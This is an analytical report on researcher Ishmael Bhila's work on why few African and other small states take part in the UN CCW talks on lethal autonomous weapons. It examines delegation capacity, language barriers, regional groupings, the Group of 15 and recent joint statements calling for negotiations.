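# Ishmael Bhila on African States in the UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons

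## Who Bhila is and how the Geneva talks work

Ishmael Bhila, a researcher at Paderborn University in Germany, studies how small states take part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and which states have a voice there. An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Bhila's academic work covers small states in several parts of the world, but his campaigning is mostly about Africa.

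Bhila has a first degree in sociology from Great Zimbabwe University and a master's in international relations from Midlands State University, also in Zimbabwe, and has held project jobs in Zimbabwe, Uganda and Hong Kong, according to his University of Siegen profile. He began his doctorate, on inequality and exclusion in the talks, at the University of Portsmouth in England. In 2024 he went to Paderborn as a fellow of "Meaningful Human Control", a German research network that offers fellowships to scholars from the Global South. Later that year Paderborn University (2024) announced that he would stay to complete the doctorate under Jutta Weber, the media sociologist who leads the network. He has been a research associate at Paderborn since 1 October 2024, according to his staff page there. He also held a fellowship in 2024 and 2025 at "Media of Cooperation", a research centre at Siegen.

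He has also directed Virtual Planet Africa since 2017. The organisation tries to bring young Africans into politics and international law, and it wants African states fully involved in the Geneva talks. Both Bhila and the organisation belong to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published him on its blog. According to his ICRC biography, he works in the campaign to bring more African states into the effort for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it.

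Bhila's publication list at Paderborn University starts in 2023 with an article on street vendors in Harare, written with E. Chiwenga. Two pieces followed in 2024 on algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in a computer system that falls more heavily on some groups of people than on others. He co-wrote one of them with Ingvild Bode, who leads the AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark. AutoNorms examines how autonomous and AI technologies in weapons change international norms on the use of force, according to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, an EU project summary. *Strained missions* (Bhila, 2024) examines the obstacles the diplomats face. His newest article, *Decentring the governance of AI in the military* (Bhila, 2026), argues that people from formerly colonised countries appear in this debate as victims or hardly at all, although they too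 help to make the norms.

### The treaty and the talks

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the CCW consists of a framework convention, which sets out how states join and add new rules, and protocols, which contain the actual restrictions. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars. Any state that has joined the convention, known as a High Contracting Party, may propose another protocol, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth.

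The 1995 laser protocol is the most relevant precedent because states agreed on it before anyone had used the weapon. Bhila presents it as the example to follow. Although he is a member of Stop Killer Robots, he also told the Research Society of International Law (RSIL) in Pakistan in a 2023 interview that trying to ban AWS completely was futile because they were already so far along in production and use.

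The subject reached the CCW in 2013, after Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote a report on it. The parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists three such meetings, held for discussion in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the UN's usual term). In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) with a mandate to agree on possible recommendations. The GGE first met in November 2017 and had settled on eleven guiding principles by 2019. In 2021 it met for twenty days but adopted no substantive report.

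Since 2024 the GGE has worked on a draft called the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revises from session to session. The group's task, as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allow one delegation to believe it is drafting a treaty while another believes it is drafting guidelines. The mandate runs out in 2026, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that the chair hoped to send a finished text to the CCW's Review Conference that November.

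"Group of Governmental Experts" sounds like a small panel. In fact every High Contracting Party is a member, and by March 2025 there were 128 of them, on the count in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may come too, but as observers, and observers can find the door shut. In November 2023 the parties met to decide the GGE's next mandate. They discussed it in closed session and kept observers out of the room on the last day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. (Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament group that follows the talks and favours a treaty, so it has its own reasons to mind.)

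Many African states can attend only as observers. Kenya, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zimbabwe were all outside the convention in March 2025. Egypt, Nigeria and Sudan signed it in the early 1980s, which entitles them to attend, but never ratified it. So Nigeria has helped to write treaty proposals in the GGE but has no veto over what happens to them.

Each party to the CCW has a veto, because the CCW takes decisions by consensus. In the UN General Assembly, a majority is enough. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* says this difference clearly mattered to states when they brought the subject to the CCW. The rule formally makes Sierra Leone the equal of Russia, but Bhila doubts that it does so in practice. He writes that Russia or the United States can block a report without political consequences, while a small state's diplomat who takes a quick decision without clearance from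 the capital risks disaster.

But he does not conclude that voting would be better. Voting takes little effort from a small state, but the state often had no part in writing the text. Consensus forces every delegation to work through the technical detail and, in his view, makes for more effective law. That takes time and expertise, which small missions are short of.

African states coordinate at the UN through the African Group, a caucus that makes joint statements for them but has no veto. The parties to the CCW also form regional groups, each with a coordinator who may speak for it. UNODA warns that these groups differ in membership from those with similar names in other forums, so a regional statement in Geneva may represent different states from one made under a similar name in New York.

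### Bhila's terms

Bhila takes his definition of an AWS from a paper that the State of Palestine submitted to the talks in March 2023. It defines an AWS as a system that, once activated by a person, processes sensor data to select targets and engage them with force, without human intervention. The definition is mainstream, and taking it from Palestine rather than one of the big military powers fits the rest of his approach.

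He then loosens it. Autonomy need not be "full", he says, because software that supports decisions in war and automated systems that people still operate also affect the security of small states and the dignity of their people. The concern is fair, but including these systems makes some of his evidence harder to use. Harm from a program that recommends targets to an officer is not by itself evidence about a weapon that fires without one, and a treaty that followed the Palestinian wording would not cover the program.

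Bhila calls a state "small" if it is weak relative to the middle and great powers it has to deal with. Area and population have almost nothing to do with it. A state of the Global South qualifies if it meets any three of six criteria: it is less militarised than Western states, has no regional alliance like NATO to protect it, is economically vulnerable, has a history of marginalisation in the international system, has little capability to influence foreign policy, and is politically fragile at home.

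The relational idea suits a study of disarmament talks, since a country without much of an army depends on law for its safety, whatever its size. But meeting three of the six criteria is easy, and a former colony outside NATO with modest armed forces already does. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, belongs to the Group of 15, the cross-regional drafting group that Bhila presents as an achievement of small states. It may well be weak compared with the United States, but it is far larger and more powerful than Sierra Leone, another member. In the RSIL interview, Bhila himself named Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt as the African states that might be moving towards developing autonomous weapons. His findings about a one-person mission from a country of eight million may not apply to them.

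Bhila calls his approach postcolonial. He sees the gap between a delegation of eight experts and a delegation of one as a legacy of colonial rule as well as a matter of budgets, because colonial rule shaped both the distribution of wealth and arms and the institutions in which states write the law of war. Scholars who look only at great-power competition slight other states again by treating them as onlookers. So he starts from the diplomats of small states and examines both what they achieve and what holds them back. He also concedes that wars within the Global South weaken the moral case its diplomats make for disarmament.

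Bhila's interviews are good evidence that delegations are short of people and time, but they make it difficult to judge how much the colonial part of his explanation adds. As he notes, Diana Panke and other scholars of small states had already described many of the same shortages. All ten of his interviewees represent states of the Global South. Speaking to an overstretched delegation from a small European country as well would have helped show whether former colonies face obstacles beyond those of any small mission.

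Bhila told RSIL that the concept of the "Global South" was "almost useless" for analysing who takes part in the AWS talks and where they differ. He objects to how scholars use it, as a label for everyone who is not European or American. In these talks, he said, the label groups Russia, China and India with states that want regulation, although those three in effect side with the United States and Britain in wanting next to none. Many people would not count Russia as part of the Global South, which weakens the example somewhat. He likes "Third World" even less and calls it colonial.

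China fits Bhila's grouping less neatly than Russia does. Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that China at first joined Global South countries in backing a new treaty to ban some AI weapons. It became clear only over time that China wanted a ban so narrow that it left out much of what armies already do. Bhila's grouping is right about the practical effect, but for some years China's declared position was closer to that of the states he wants to separate it from.

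Bhila still uses the phrase "Global South". *Strained missions*, published a year after the interview, uses it in its full title and throughout the text, but narrows it to "small states from the Global South". He also accepts that Türkiye, Pakistan, India, Palestine and Cuba all refuse to have rules imposed on them and demand real sovereign equality. They differ in whether they are building the weapons.

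### The evidence in *Strained missions*

Between May and December 2023 Bhila interviewed ten diplomats at missions in Geneva, each from a different state. Four of the states were African, three Asian, two Latin American and one Middle Eastern. Each diplomat handled all disarmament matters in Geneva for their state, with no colleague to share the work. Bhila promised them anonymity and does not name their countries.

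He also observed the GGE in person and online from 2022 onwards, and reviewed recordings of its sessions back to 2017. Researchers call this method event ethnography. They study a meeting as an anthropologist might study a village, noting who speaks, for how long, about what, and who is missing. Bhila then tagged his notes and the interviews by theme in NVivo, a text analysis program, and built his account from the themes that emerged.

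Ten interviews are a respectable number for work of this kind, because the people who know the subject are few and busy, but the conclusions about Africa rest on only four. None of the four African states had more than 15 million people, so the sample leaves out South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt, which Bhila credits with taking a full part since 2013. It also leaves out states without a mission in Geneva, whose absence most needs explaining. At least one interviewee did come from a country with little interest in the subject and said that even thinking about autonomous weapons was "far-fetched", but that country still had someone in Geneva.

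The interviews are also anonymous. The quotations are identified by date at most, so readers usually cannot tell which come from African diplomats. One diplomat complains that many capitals are twelve or fourteen hours by plane from Geneva, which fits Asia or Latin America at least as well as Africa. Nor can anyone compare what a diplomat said in private with what that diplomat's state said in the talks. The interviews are also three years old, and positions have changed since then. Varella (2026) reports that a group of African states joined the call for negotiations at the GGE's March 2026 session.

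Bhila also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and has sent submissions on them to UN bodies through Virtual Planet Africa. This work probably helps him get interviews, and it has given him years of familiarity with the meetings. It also gives him a stake in finding that small states matter and that the military powers obstruct them. In the disclaimer to *Strained missions*, he declares no conflict of interest and names the Siegen centre as a funder, but doesn't mention his membership of the campaign. Membership is not a financial interest, and he is open about it elsewhere, but someone reading only the article would still want to know. Readers can easily check his accounts of what delegates said in open session against the UN's public recordings, but they see only the interview material he selected.

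## Why few African states take part

In 2023 Bhila told RSIL that 17 of Africa's 54 states (31 per cent) had contributed to the GGE at least once since 2017. This is a generous measure, because one statement in nearly six years was enough to count. He also found that 26 African states, 48 per cent of the continent's total, had joined or signed the CCW. They made up 20 per cent of the 130 states that had done so, while African countries make up 28 per cent of the UN's membership, according to *The need for African centrality in the lethal autonomous weapons debate*, an article from the Indian think tank ORF. At least nine of the 26 had never spoken in the GGE, so staying outside the treaty only partly explains why few African states take part.

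The figure of 26 may be slightly low. Bhila describes it as covering both parties and signatories, but if it covers only full parties, the three African signatories bring the total to 29, just over half the continent. Bhila counted 126 parties in all and UNODA counted 128 in March 2025, so at most two African states can have joined in between. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that 128 states would discuss the draft text this year, but that was presumably the number of parties rather than a forecast of attendance.

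The attendance list from the November 2025 annual meeting of the treaty's parties gives some idea of who takes part, although that meeting is separate from the GGE. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) lists 85 parties as present, 12 of them African, and Egypt also attended as a signatory. About half of the African parties attended, compared with roughly 70 per cent of the others. Attendance at this meeting was a poor test of interest, though, because it was so short. It had been cut from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

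Governments that don't attend can still take a position. Five African states signed a joint working paper for the November meeting, but four of them (Angola, Lesotho, Mozambique and Nigeria) are not listed as present. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* reported that Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria had just joined the states that say they are ready to negotiate on the current text. Signing someone else's paper takes far less work than writing one, and no African state wrote or co-wrote any of the working papers that UNODA lists for the GGE in 2025. States submitted only two in 2026, and Egypt wrote one of them.

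### Cost, staff and language

Bhila's evidence on cost comes from Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, which found that poorer states are less likely to take part in disarmament forums. The GGE meets formally for ten days a year, and a government without a mission in Geneva has to fly someone in. In 2026 the chair also held informal rounds for the parties on 19 and 22 June and on 14, 18 and 25 August, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and planned two evening meetings during the final week. He circulated new suggestions for the text on 11 August and opened discussion of them three days later. Anyone who arrived for the formal session at the end of the month had missed these informal rounds, unless they had remotely joined the one he described as hybrid.

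Governments that do have a mission in Geneva are short of staff. Bhila told RSIL that Zimbabwe's mission had 12 people to follow around 560 UN treaties. These numbers are only a rough guide to the mission's workload, since most treaties need no attention in most weeks and Zimbabwe has not joined the treaty under which the autonomous weapons talks are held.

*Strained missions* has better evidence, because in it Bhila describes the work a single GGE session requires. A diplomat has to write statements, review earlier reports, check each provision in other states' submissions, draft working papers and respond to other delegations in the room, often while another meeting is going on elsewhere. One interviewee recalled a delegate from a weapons-producing country asking which paragraph of the GGE's report the interviewee was responsible for. The delegate had assumed that every state divided the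 report among several experts, but the interviewee had to read all of it, as would anyone handling disarmament alone for a mission.

Delegation size is at best a rough guide to capacity. In the United Nations' *List of participants* (2025) for the November meeting, the typical African delegation has three members. Togo and Tunisia sent one person each and Britain sent eight, but the United States sent four, fewer than South Africa's five, and India sent one. Job titles are a better guide. Cameroon's counsellor for disarmament also covers human rights, while Britain, France and Germany each have a head of delegation whose post is disarmament. Some European states are short of staff too. Latvia sent a first secretary and an intern, which weakens the colonial explanation for small delegations.

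The language barrier is easier to tie to colonial history. Bhila complained that the report under discussion in 2023 existed only in English, although by his count 29 African states were Francophone. That count must include countries where French is not an official language, but the problem he described continues. Of the 19 working papers for the November 2025 meeting, 15 were only in English and none was in French. Six of the twelve African parties present had registered their delegates in French.

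UN interpreters cover the formal sessions in all six official languages, so a French-speaking delegate can follow and join the debate. Drafting is harder because delegations argue over single words, and someone working in a third or fourth language has to work out the effect of a change in wording and suggest an alternative before the discussion moves on. The lack of translation therefore probably does more to stop delegates from speaking than from attending.

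### Policy, expertise and pressure

Diplomats from the United States, China, Britain, France and the European Union work from national AI policies or defence directives. Bhila writes that most small states of the Global South have no such policies or directives, so their diplomats have to judge each proposal by its immediate usefulness and then get their government's approval. He illustrates the risk to diplomats with the case of an African diplomat in New York who raised gender inequality in disarmament and received a strong warning from officials at home about introducing concepts that nobody had discussed.

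However, Bhila's own examples suggest that a government can take part in the talks without a policy on AI weapons. Costa Rica has no army and depends on international law for its security, and it has held to that principle for so long that its diplomats can quickly work out a position on a new weapon. An African government could adopt a similar principle, such as that a person must always make the decision to use force, without first writing an AI strategy, though a minister would still need to spend a few hours on the question.

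Technical help is harder for African states to get. Rich states can send specialists and fund doctorates on the subject, and the British government works closely with its universities. A lone African diplomat has to become the expert and then persuade the ministry at home that the subject deserves any time. Emigration has left fewer people who might advise that diplomat. Diplomats also rotate, so a few years later a successor has to start again.

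Algeria shows that an African government can do better. Its nine delegates in November 2025 included officials from the defence, justice, higher education and telecommunications ministries and from the national police. At least two of them, the ambassador and the higher education official, were also in Algeria's delegation to the GGE six years earlier, according to the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019). Algeria is much bigger and richer than most of the states Bhila has in mind, and few of them could copy it. But part of the difference must come from how much the government cares about the subject, which outside money cannot supply.

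A delegation can have expertise without being large. One of Bhila's interviewees described the State of Palestine's delegation as a single woman whose working paper and arguments were good enough for the American delegation to debate her and seek informal meetings. Her example is encouraging, but it would be hard for a state to plan on finding someone like her.

Bhila's most serious claim is about pressure on developing states. He reports that some hold back issues in the GGE in exchange for support in trade and development forums. When he asked a small state's diplomat for a view on the discussions, the diplomat said the delegation was waiting to see what its partners thought. Bhila took this to mean that the delegation could not settle its position until China and Russia had said whether they supported a treaty.

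This is plausible, and states under such pressure rarely make it public. But Bhila does not say how many interviewees described such bargains, which powers made them, or what issue any state gave up. The diplomat waiting for partners is not evidence of a threat or a reward, since small states often look to friendly governments simply because those governments have studied the issue. Bhila also says that alignment matters less in the CCW than in forums that vote. And a government that has agreed to drop its objections still has a reason to attend, because its delegate can keep that promise by staying silent in the meeting. Pressure may explain why some African states say little in the GGE, but it is a weak explanation for why states don't attend.

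Dependence on foreign weapons may have a similar effect. *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, published by ISS Africa, a South African research institute, observes that the continent's arms suppliers are not keen on restricting these weapons. A government that buys its drones from one of those suppliers might well hesitate to campaign against autonomous weapons the supplier may sell next, though Bhila's interviews do not test this.

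### The priorities argument and the Kargu-2

African governments have more urgent problems. Bhila lists armed conflict, terrorism, insurgency, the after-effects of Covid-19, energy shortages and the war in Ukraine, and in *Strained missions* he adds debt. The phrase "bread and butter" came up in three of his ten interviews. Small states also get results by being selective about the issues they engage on. One diplomat told him that Barbados engages only on climate change, where it is strong enough to influence the negotiations.

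Bhila calls it counterproductive for African governments to put autonomous weapons aside in this way, because others will use the weapons against them. Small states lack the systems to detect and stop such attacks. He told RSIL that armed groups will also get the technology, since it only takes adding AI to an existing drone, and more than 30 private companies were already developing these weapons by 2019. ISS Africa's *Is Africa ready for weapons that call their own shots?* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of small arms in Africa, which have regularly ended up with armed groups. On this view, autonomous weapons are part of the insurgency problem rather than a competing priority.

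Bhila's argument is stronger for Africa as a whole than for any one government. If a treaty would protect all 54 states, each gains from it whether or not its own diplomat helped write it. But one ministry has to pay to send that diplomat, and one more delegation is unlikely to bring about a treaty. A finance minister can accept everything Bhila says about the danger and still decline to pay. To answer that minister, Bhila would have to show what a state loses by leaving the work to Sierra Leone or South Africa. His point that absent states end up with rules that ignore their concerns is the start of an answer.

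His main evidence that the danger has already arrived is the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. He told RSIL that the first autonomous weapon had been "used against Libya". This claim comes from a March 2021 report by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya. The report covered fighting in 2020 between the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, which Turkey supported, and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator.

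The panel, however, was describing what the weapon could do. It did not document a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or establish that anyone had died in one. An operator can also fly the drone and choose the target, and STM has said that the drone does not attack unless a person gives the order. The wreckage would look much the same whether a person or the drone chose the target. ISS Africa therefore writes that the first use "allegedly" took place in Libya. Bhila has also become more careful, and *Strained missions* says that the first recorded use "is believed to have been" there.

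"Against Libya" is also misleading, because the drones were helping one Libyan side against another. The case is therefore as much an example of an African government benefiting from the weapon as of African troops being targeted by it, and other governments fighting insurgents may conclude that they should buy some. Bhila's warning about the spread of the technology does not depend on what happened in Libya. But without a confirmed case it is a forecast, and forecasts are the easiest warnings for a ministry dealing with an insurgency to put off.

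### Sponsorship, New York and regional meetings

The CCW has a sponsorship programme that pays for delegates to attend. According to the United Nations transcript, it brought ten delegates to the second GGE session of 2026, with money from Australia, China, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Slovenia. The chair did not say where the ten were from, but he hoped that they would consider joining the convention, so at least some must have come from states outside it. Even if all ten had come from different African states outside the convention, they would have represented little more than a third of the 28 that Bhila counts. The programme helps with travel costs, but it doesn't provide delegates with instructions from home or a colleague to share the work on the text.

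The UN General Assembly gave states another way to take part when it held informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. States did not have to belong to the CCW, and nearly every government already has a mission in the city. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, reported that at least 96 states took an active part and that the meeting was meant partly for delegations not represented at the GGE. Sierra Leone sent its foreign minister to the opening, and Algeria, Egypt and Malawi also spoke.

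It is unclear how much the change of venue helped. Ninety-one states, counting Egypt and the observers, attended the 31-minute meeting in Geneva that November. Taking part in a two-day debate demands far more than attending half an hour of procedure, so New York did better than the two totals suggest. But Acheson's account gives no regional breakdown, and three of the four African states it mentions were already CCW parties or signatories with delegations at the November meeting. A fair test would be to count the African states that spoke in New York but had never spoken in Geneva. The consultations also had no power to adopt rules, and Australia, speaking for 21 states, argued that any process outside the GGE would be a step backwards.

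Regional meetings are cheaper to attend, and the organisers can choose the working languages. Sierra Leone's ambassador in Geneva, Lansana Gberie, argued for them after his country hosted West African states in Freetown in April 2024. In *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (Ighobor, 2024), he said the conference brought in some states that were outside the CCW or had never taken part in its discussions. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has also organised a regional consultation for Africa on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, according to UNODA. Such meetings can reach the officials in the capitals whom a lone diplomat in Geneva has to convince.

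Bhila's interviews suggest that getting more African delegates into the room would not be enough. All ten of his interviewees already had a post in Geneva, and they still described the missing policies, the absent experts and the unread paragraphs. A sponsored delegate who arrives for a week will face the same problems with less time to solve them.

Still, attending the talks can lead a state to join. Singapore at first saw no point in joining, attended as an observer, and then began the process of becoming a party in 2023. Bhila thinks it may have wanted to protect its AI industry, which few African states have. Sponsorship would probably help those states more if it paid for the same person to attend several sessions, and if that person had drafts in French and someone at the ministry to call. Governments that cannot manage that can share the work by drafting with other states.

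## What African states have asked for, and through which groups

African states have mostly spoken about autonomous weapons through groups, which lets dozens of governments share one statement. On 9 April 2018, South Africa delivered a statement for the African Group at a GGE session in Geneva. A week later, Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer at the University of Johannesburg, wrote in the Mail & Guardian that the group had called for a ban (*South Africa should lead effort to ban killer robots*, 2018). Before the session, 22 states had individually asked for a ban, and five of them were African: Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe.

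This was part of a wider movement. Bode (2019), in *Norm-making and the Global South*, described a growing number of Global South states that took an active part in the talks and wanted a preventive ban. But at most two of the five African governments, Algeria and Uganda, had a veto in the CCW, because the others were not full parties.

By 2021 the African Group was asking for something different. It told the GGE that it wanted a new legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control, the principle that people must keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to answer for each use of force. This description comes from ECOWAS's *Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), the communiqué of a meeting of West African states. (ECOWAS is the Economic Community of West African States.)

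### A ban, or prohibitions and regulations

A total ban would forbid states to develop, make or use any weapon that met the definition of an autonomous weapon. A treaty of prohibitions and regulations, which diplomats call the "two-tier" approach, would outlaw some autonomous weapons and set limits on the rest. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles counts as an autonomous weapon, so a total ban would cover it. A two-tier treaty could allow the gun, perhaps with rules on where and for how long a crew may switch it on, and still forbid a drone that seeks out and attacks people.

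States must then agree on which weapons belong in which tier. The UN Secretary-General wants to prohibit systems that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and to regulate all others. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit systems that target people, and complained in its *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the GGE's rolling text did not prohibit them.

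The African Group may have moved less between 2018 and 2021 than the two labels suggest. Chengeta wanted a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which would probably not have covered some of the systems that a two-tier treaty would regulate. South African members of parliament later proposed a similarly limited ban, which a two-tier treaty could include. According to the Parliament of South Africa, its delegation to an Inter-Parliamentary Union assembly called for a binding instrument to ban autonomous weapons "not under human control or supervision".

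The two descriptions of the African Group's position also come from people who had a reason to describe the Group's words in the terms they preferred. Chengeta was campaigning for a ban, and the West African representatives were asking for prohibitions and regulations.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, also took up the subject in 2021. According to a later summary by ECOWAS members, the Commission used Resolution 473 to draw attention to the need for meaningful human control over autonomy in weapons and for the protection of human dignity in the use of AI and robotics. Going by that summary, the Commission endorsed the principle behind a treaty but did not ask for one. Its support is still useful to African diplomats, because they can present human control as African human rights policy as well as a demand from foreign campaigners.

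### The Freetown Communiqué

Sierra Leone hosted the West African meeting in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024. The representatives committed to supporting the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations. They cited the region's history, in which badly regulated arms had made conflict and terrorism worse. They expected autonomous weapons to become easy to copy and trade, and so to reach criminal networks and armed groups. They also feared an arms race that would undo regional efforts to build peace through economic and political integration. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Lansana Gberie, warned in his interview with Ighobor that such a race could divert money from peacebuilding and development.

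The representatives thought AI could support economic growth if countries developed and shared it fairly. They wanted new rules to strengthen human rights law and international criminal law as well as international humanitarian law.

But the communiqué leaves the hardest choices open: which weapons a treaty should prohibit, and whether states should negotiate it in the CCW or elsewhere. The representatives did not yet have a common West African position, but they endorsed "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position".

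### Bhila's view of a ban

Bhila told RSIL in 2023 that a complete ban was futile, but he thought the time for new law was "now". Once autonomous weapons were in full use, he thought, they would be as hard to control as guns. He also thought campaigners had largely failed to attach a stigma to the weapons, which people had instead made "sound sexy to the public". He said the Global South might rally quickly after a disaster, but he compared that to learning from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

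Bhila gives up on a ban because he thinks production and use are too far along, but that doesn't make a ban futile. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them in 1997. Existing stocks do make a ban harder to achieve, because some governments would have to give up weapons they already have. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, however, so Bhila's argument is stronger if the aim is to bind the states that build autonomous weapons. Even then, a two-tier treaty would meet the same resistance wherever it prohibited a weapon that one of those states already had.

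Bhila's position is in practice close to that of Stop Killer Robots, the campaign he belongs to. By 2025 the campaign was describing a two-tier approach as common ground among states and urging them to negotiate on it. His position also fits what the African Group asked for in 2021 and what West African states asked for in Freetown.

### Bhila's criticism of the African Group

Bhila is much less happy with how African states make these demands. In *Strained missions* he argues that the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a large bloc that began with states outside the Cold War alliances, have become "mere ideological spaces where political solidarity is pledged". These groups may have served small states well in the past, he writes, but they have had little success producing new knowledge about security.

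His evidence comes mainly from three diplomats. One told him that the state in the chair writes the group's statement by taking what earlier chairs said and changing a few things to suit the moment. Another said that the members might have common positions in some areas but had none on disarmament. The third, from a NAM state, said that autonomous weapons were very far from the members' common interest. This diplomat also thought that big geopolitical groups make it harder to learn what other states want and what worries them, which a negotiator needs to know.

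The complaint about disagreement fits NAM better than the African Group. NAM includes India, which opposes new rules, and Palestine, which helps to draft them, so its joint statements cannot be very specific. African states have also differed, but the African Group still asked for a legally binding instrument in 2021. Bhila mentions only the Group's statements of 2017 and 2018. If the Group moved from asking for a ban to asking for prohibitions and regulations in between, at least some of its members were doing more than copying others.

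Reusing old wording also helps the overstretched missions that Bhila describes. Their diplomats can accept a sentence that their governments have accepted before, while a new one might need clearance from all 54 governments. All members can support the resulting statement, although it will rarely contain anything new to the GGE.

Size does not rule out technical work either. The African Union's members agreed on a detailed common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG*. (The OEWG was a UN working group on cybersecurity.) Organisers first trained more than 200 African diplomats and experts. An expert working group then refined the text until it reached consensus, and the Union's Peace and Security Council adopted it unanimously. Agreeing on how existing law applies is probably easier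 than agreeing on which weapons to give up. But the example suggests that African states lack a comparable text on autonomous weapons at least partly because nobody has organised and paid for the work.

### The Group of 15

Bhila's preferred alternative is the Group of 15 (G15). It began in 2020, when Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines, frustrated that regulation was falling behind the technology, began writing papers together and supporting each other in debates. Peru, El Salvador and Uruguay joined them, followed by Argentina, Ecuador, Palestine and Sierra Leone. In 2021 the ten states submitted their first joint working paper. By January 2024 Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria had also joined, bringing the total to 15.

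The 2021 paper set out elements of a framework for autonomous weapons, including human control and human-machine interaction. It drew on IHL, human rights law and international criminal law, which West African representatives also named in Freetown three years later. Sierra Leone had signed the paper and hosted the conference, so it probably brought some of the group's ideas into the regional text. If so, Bhila draws too sharp a contrast between technical and regional groups, because a state that belongs to both can draft proposals in the technical group and then win support for them in the regional one.

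In March 2022 ten states proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol. Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria were now among them, while Ecuador, El Salvador and Peru were not, so the group's membership varied somewhat from paper to paper. The states also submitted a full draft treaty titled "Draft Protocol VI". Bhila credits the draft with changing how the big powers wrote their own proposals.

The G15 also tried to widen the argument beyond compliance with IHL. Russia and the United States held that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons, so states need no new law. IHL requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. By that reasoning, a machine that one day did all this better than a soldier would be acceptable. According to Bhila, the G15 states answer that human control over force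 has value in itself, however well the machine performs. He describes their aim as peace rather than "civilised violence".

The G15's position is useful to states that cannot test an American or Russian weapon for themselves, because it does not depend on how accurate the weapon is. But "intrinsic value" is hard to turn into a rule. Every army leaves some tasks to machines, and negotiators still have to decide how much human control is enough for a mine, a missile or a drone. Chengeta reported in 2018, two years before the group existed, that many states had already acknowledged the need to keep meaningful human control. The group's contribution was to build legal proposals around that idea.

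The G15 is a limited model for Africa. Only two of its 15 members are African, and ten are Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, which can discuss a draft in their own language. African states would have to work across English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. According to Bhila, the group has also relied heavily on a few gifted individuals, and diplomats eventually change posts.

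### The joint statements of 2025 and 2026

At the GGE's session in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. The only African states among them were Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone. Sierra Leone was thus the only West African state to join the statement, seventeen months after representatives had met in Freetown and promised to support urgent negotiations. States outside the CCW could also join, and three observer states did.

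The African Group then planned, and may have held, its own discussion. The UN's events calendar lists the *African Group meeting on Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2025) for 29 October 2025 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. Two weeks later, Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria added their names to the joint statement. The meeting may have helped persuade them, but the calendar entry has no papers attached and gives no outcome.

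The United Nations (2025) published the statement that November as a working paper on behalf of 44 states. Stop Killer Robots counted 46, evidently by adding the four newcomers, the fourth being Hungary, to the original 42. Malawi and Samoa had joined in September but are missing from the paper. They may not have changed their minds, since a busy mission can easily miss a deadline for signatures. The paper also lists Nigeria as a full party to the CCW, although the UN's disarmament office had listed it only as a signatory that March.

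Thirteen of the 15 members of the G15 signed the November paper, compared with five of the 54 African states. This difference supports Bhila less than it first appears to, because states join a drafting group when they already agree with it, whereas they belong to the African Group because of where they are. Even so, Argentina did not sign, and neither did the Philippines, one of the G15's three founders.

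Leadership had also passed to other states. Brazil read out the statement in September and submitted the November paper with Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, none of which belongs to the G15. In *Strained missions* Bhila had described Brazil, Chile and Mexico as holding a middle position that leaned towards voluntary guidelines. All three now said they were ready to negotiate, as did France and Germany.

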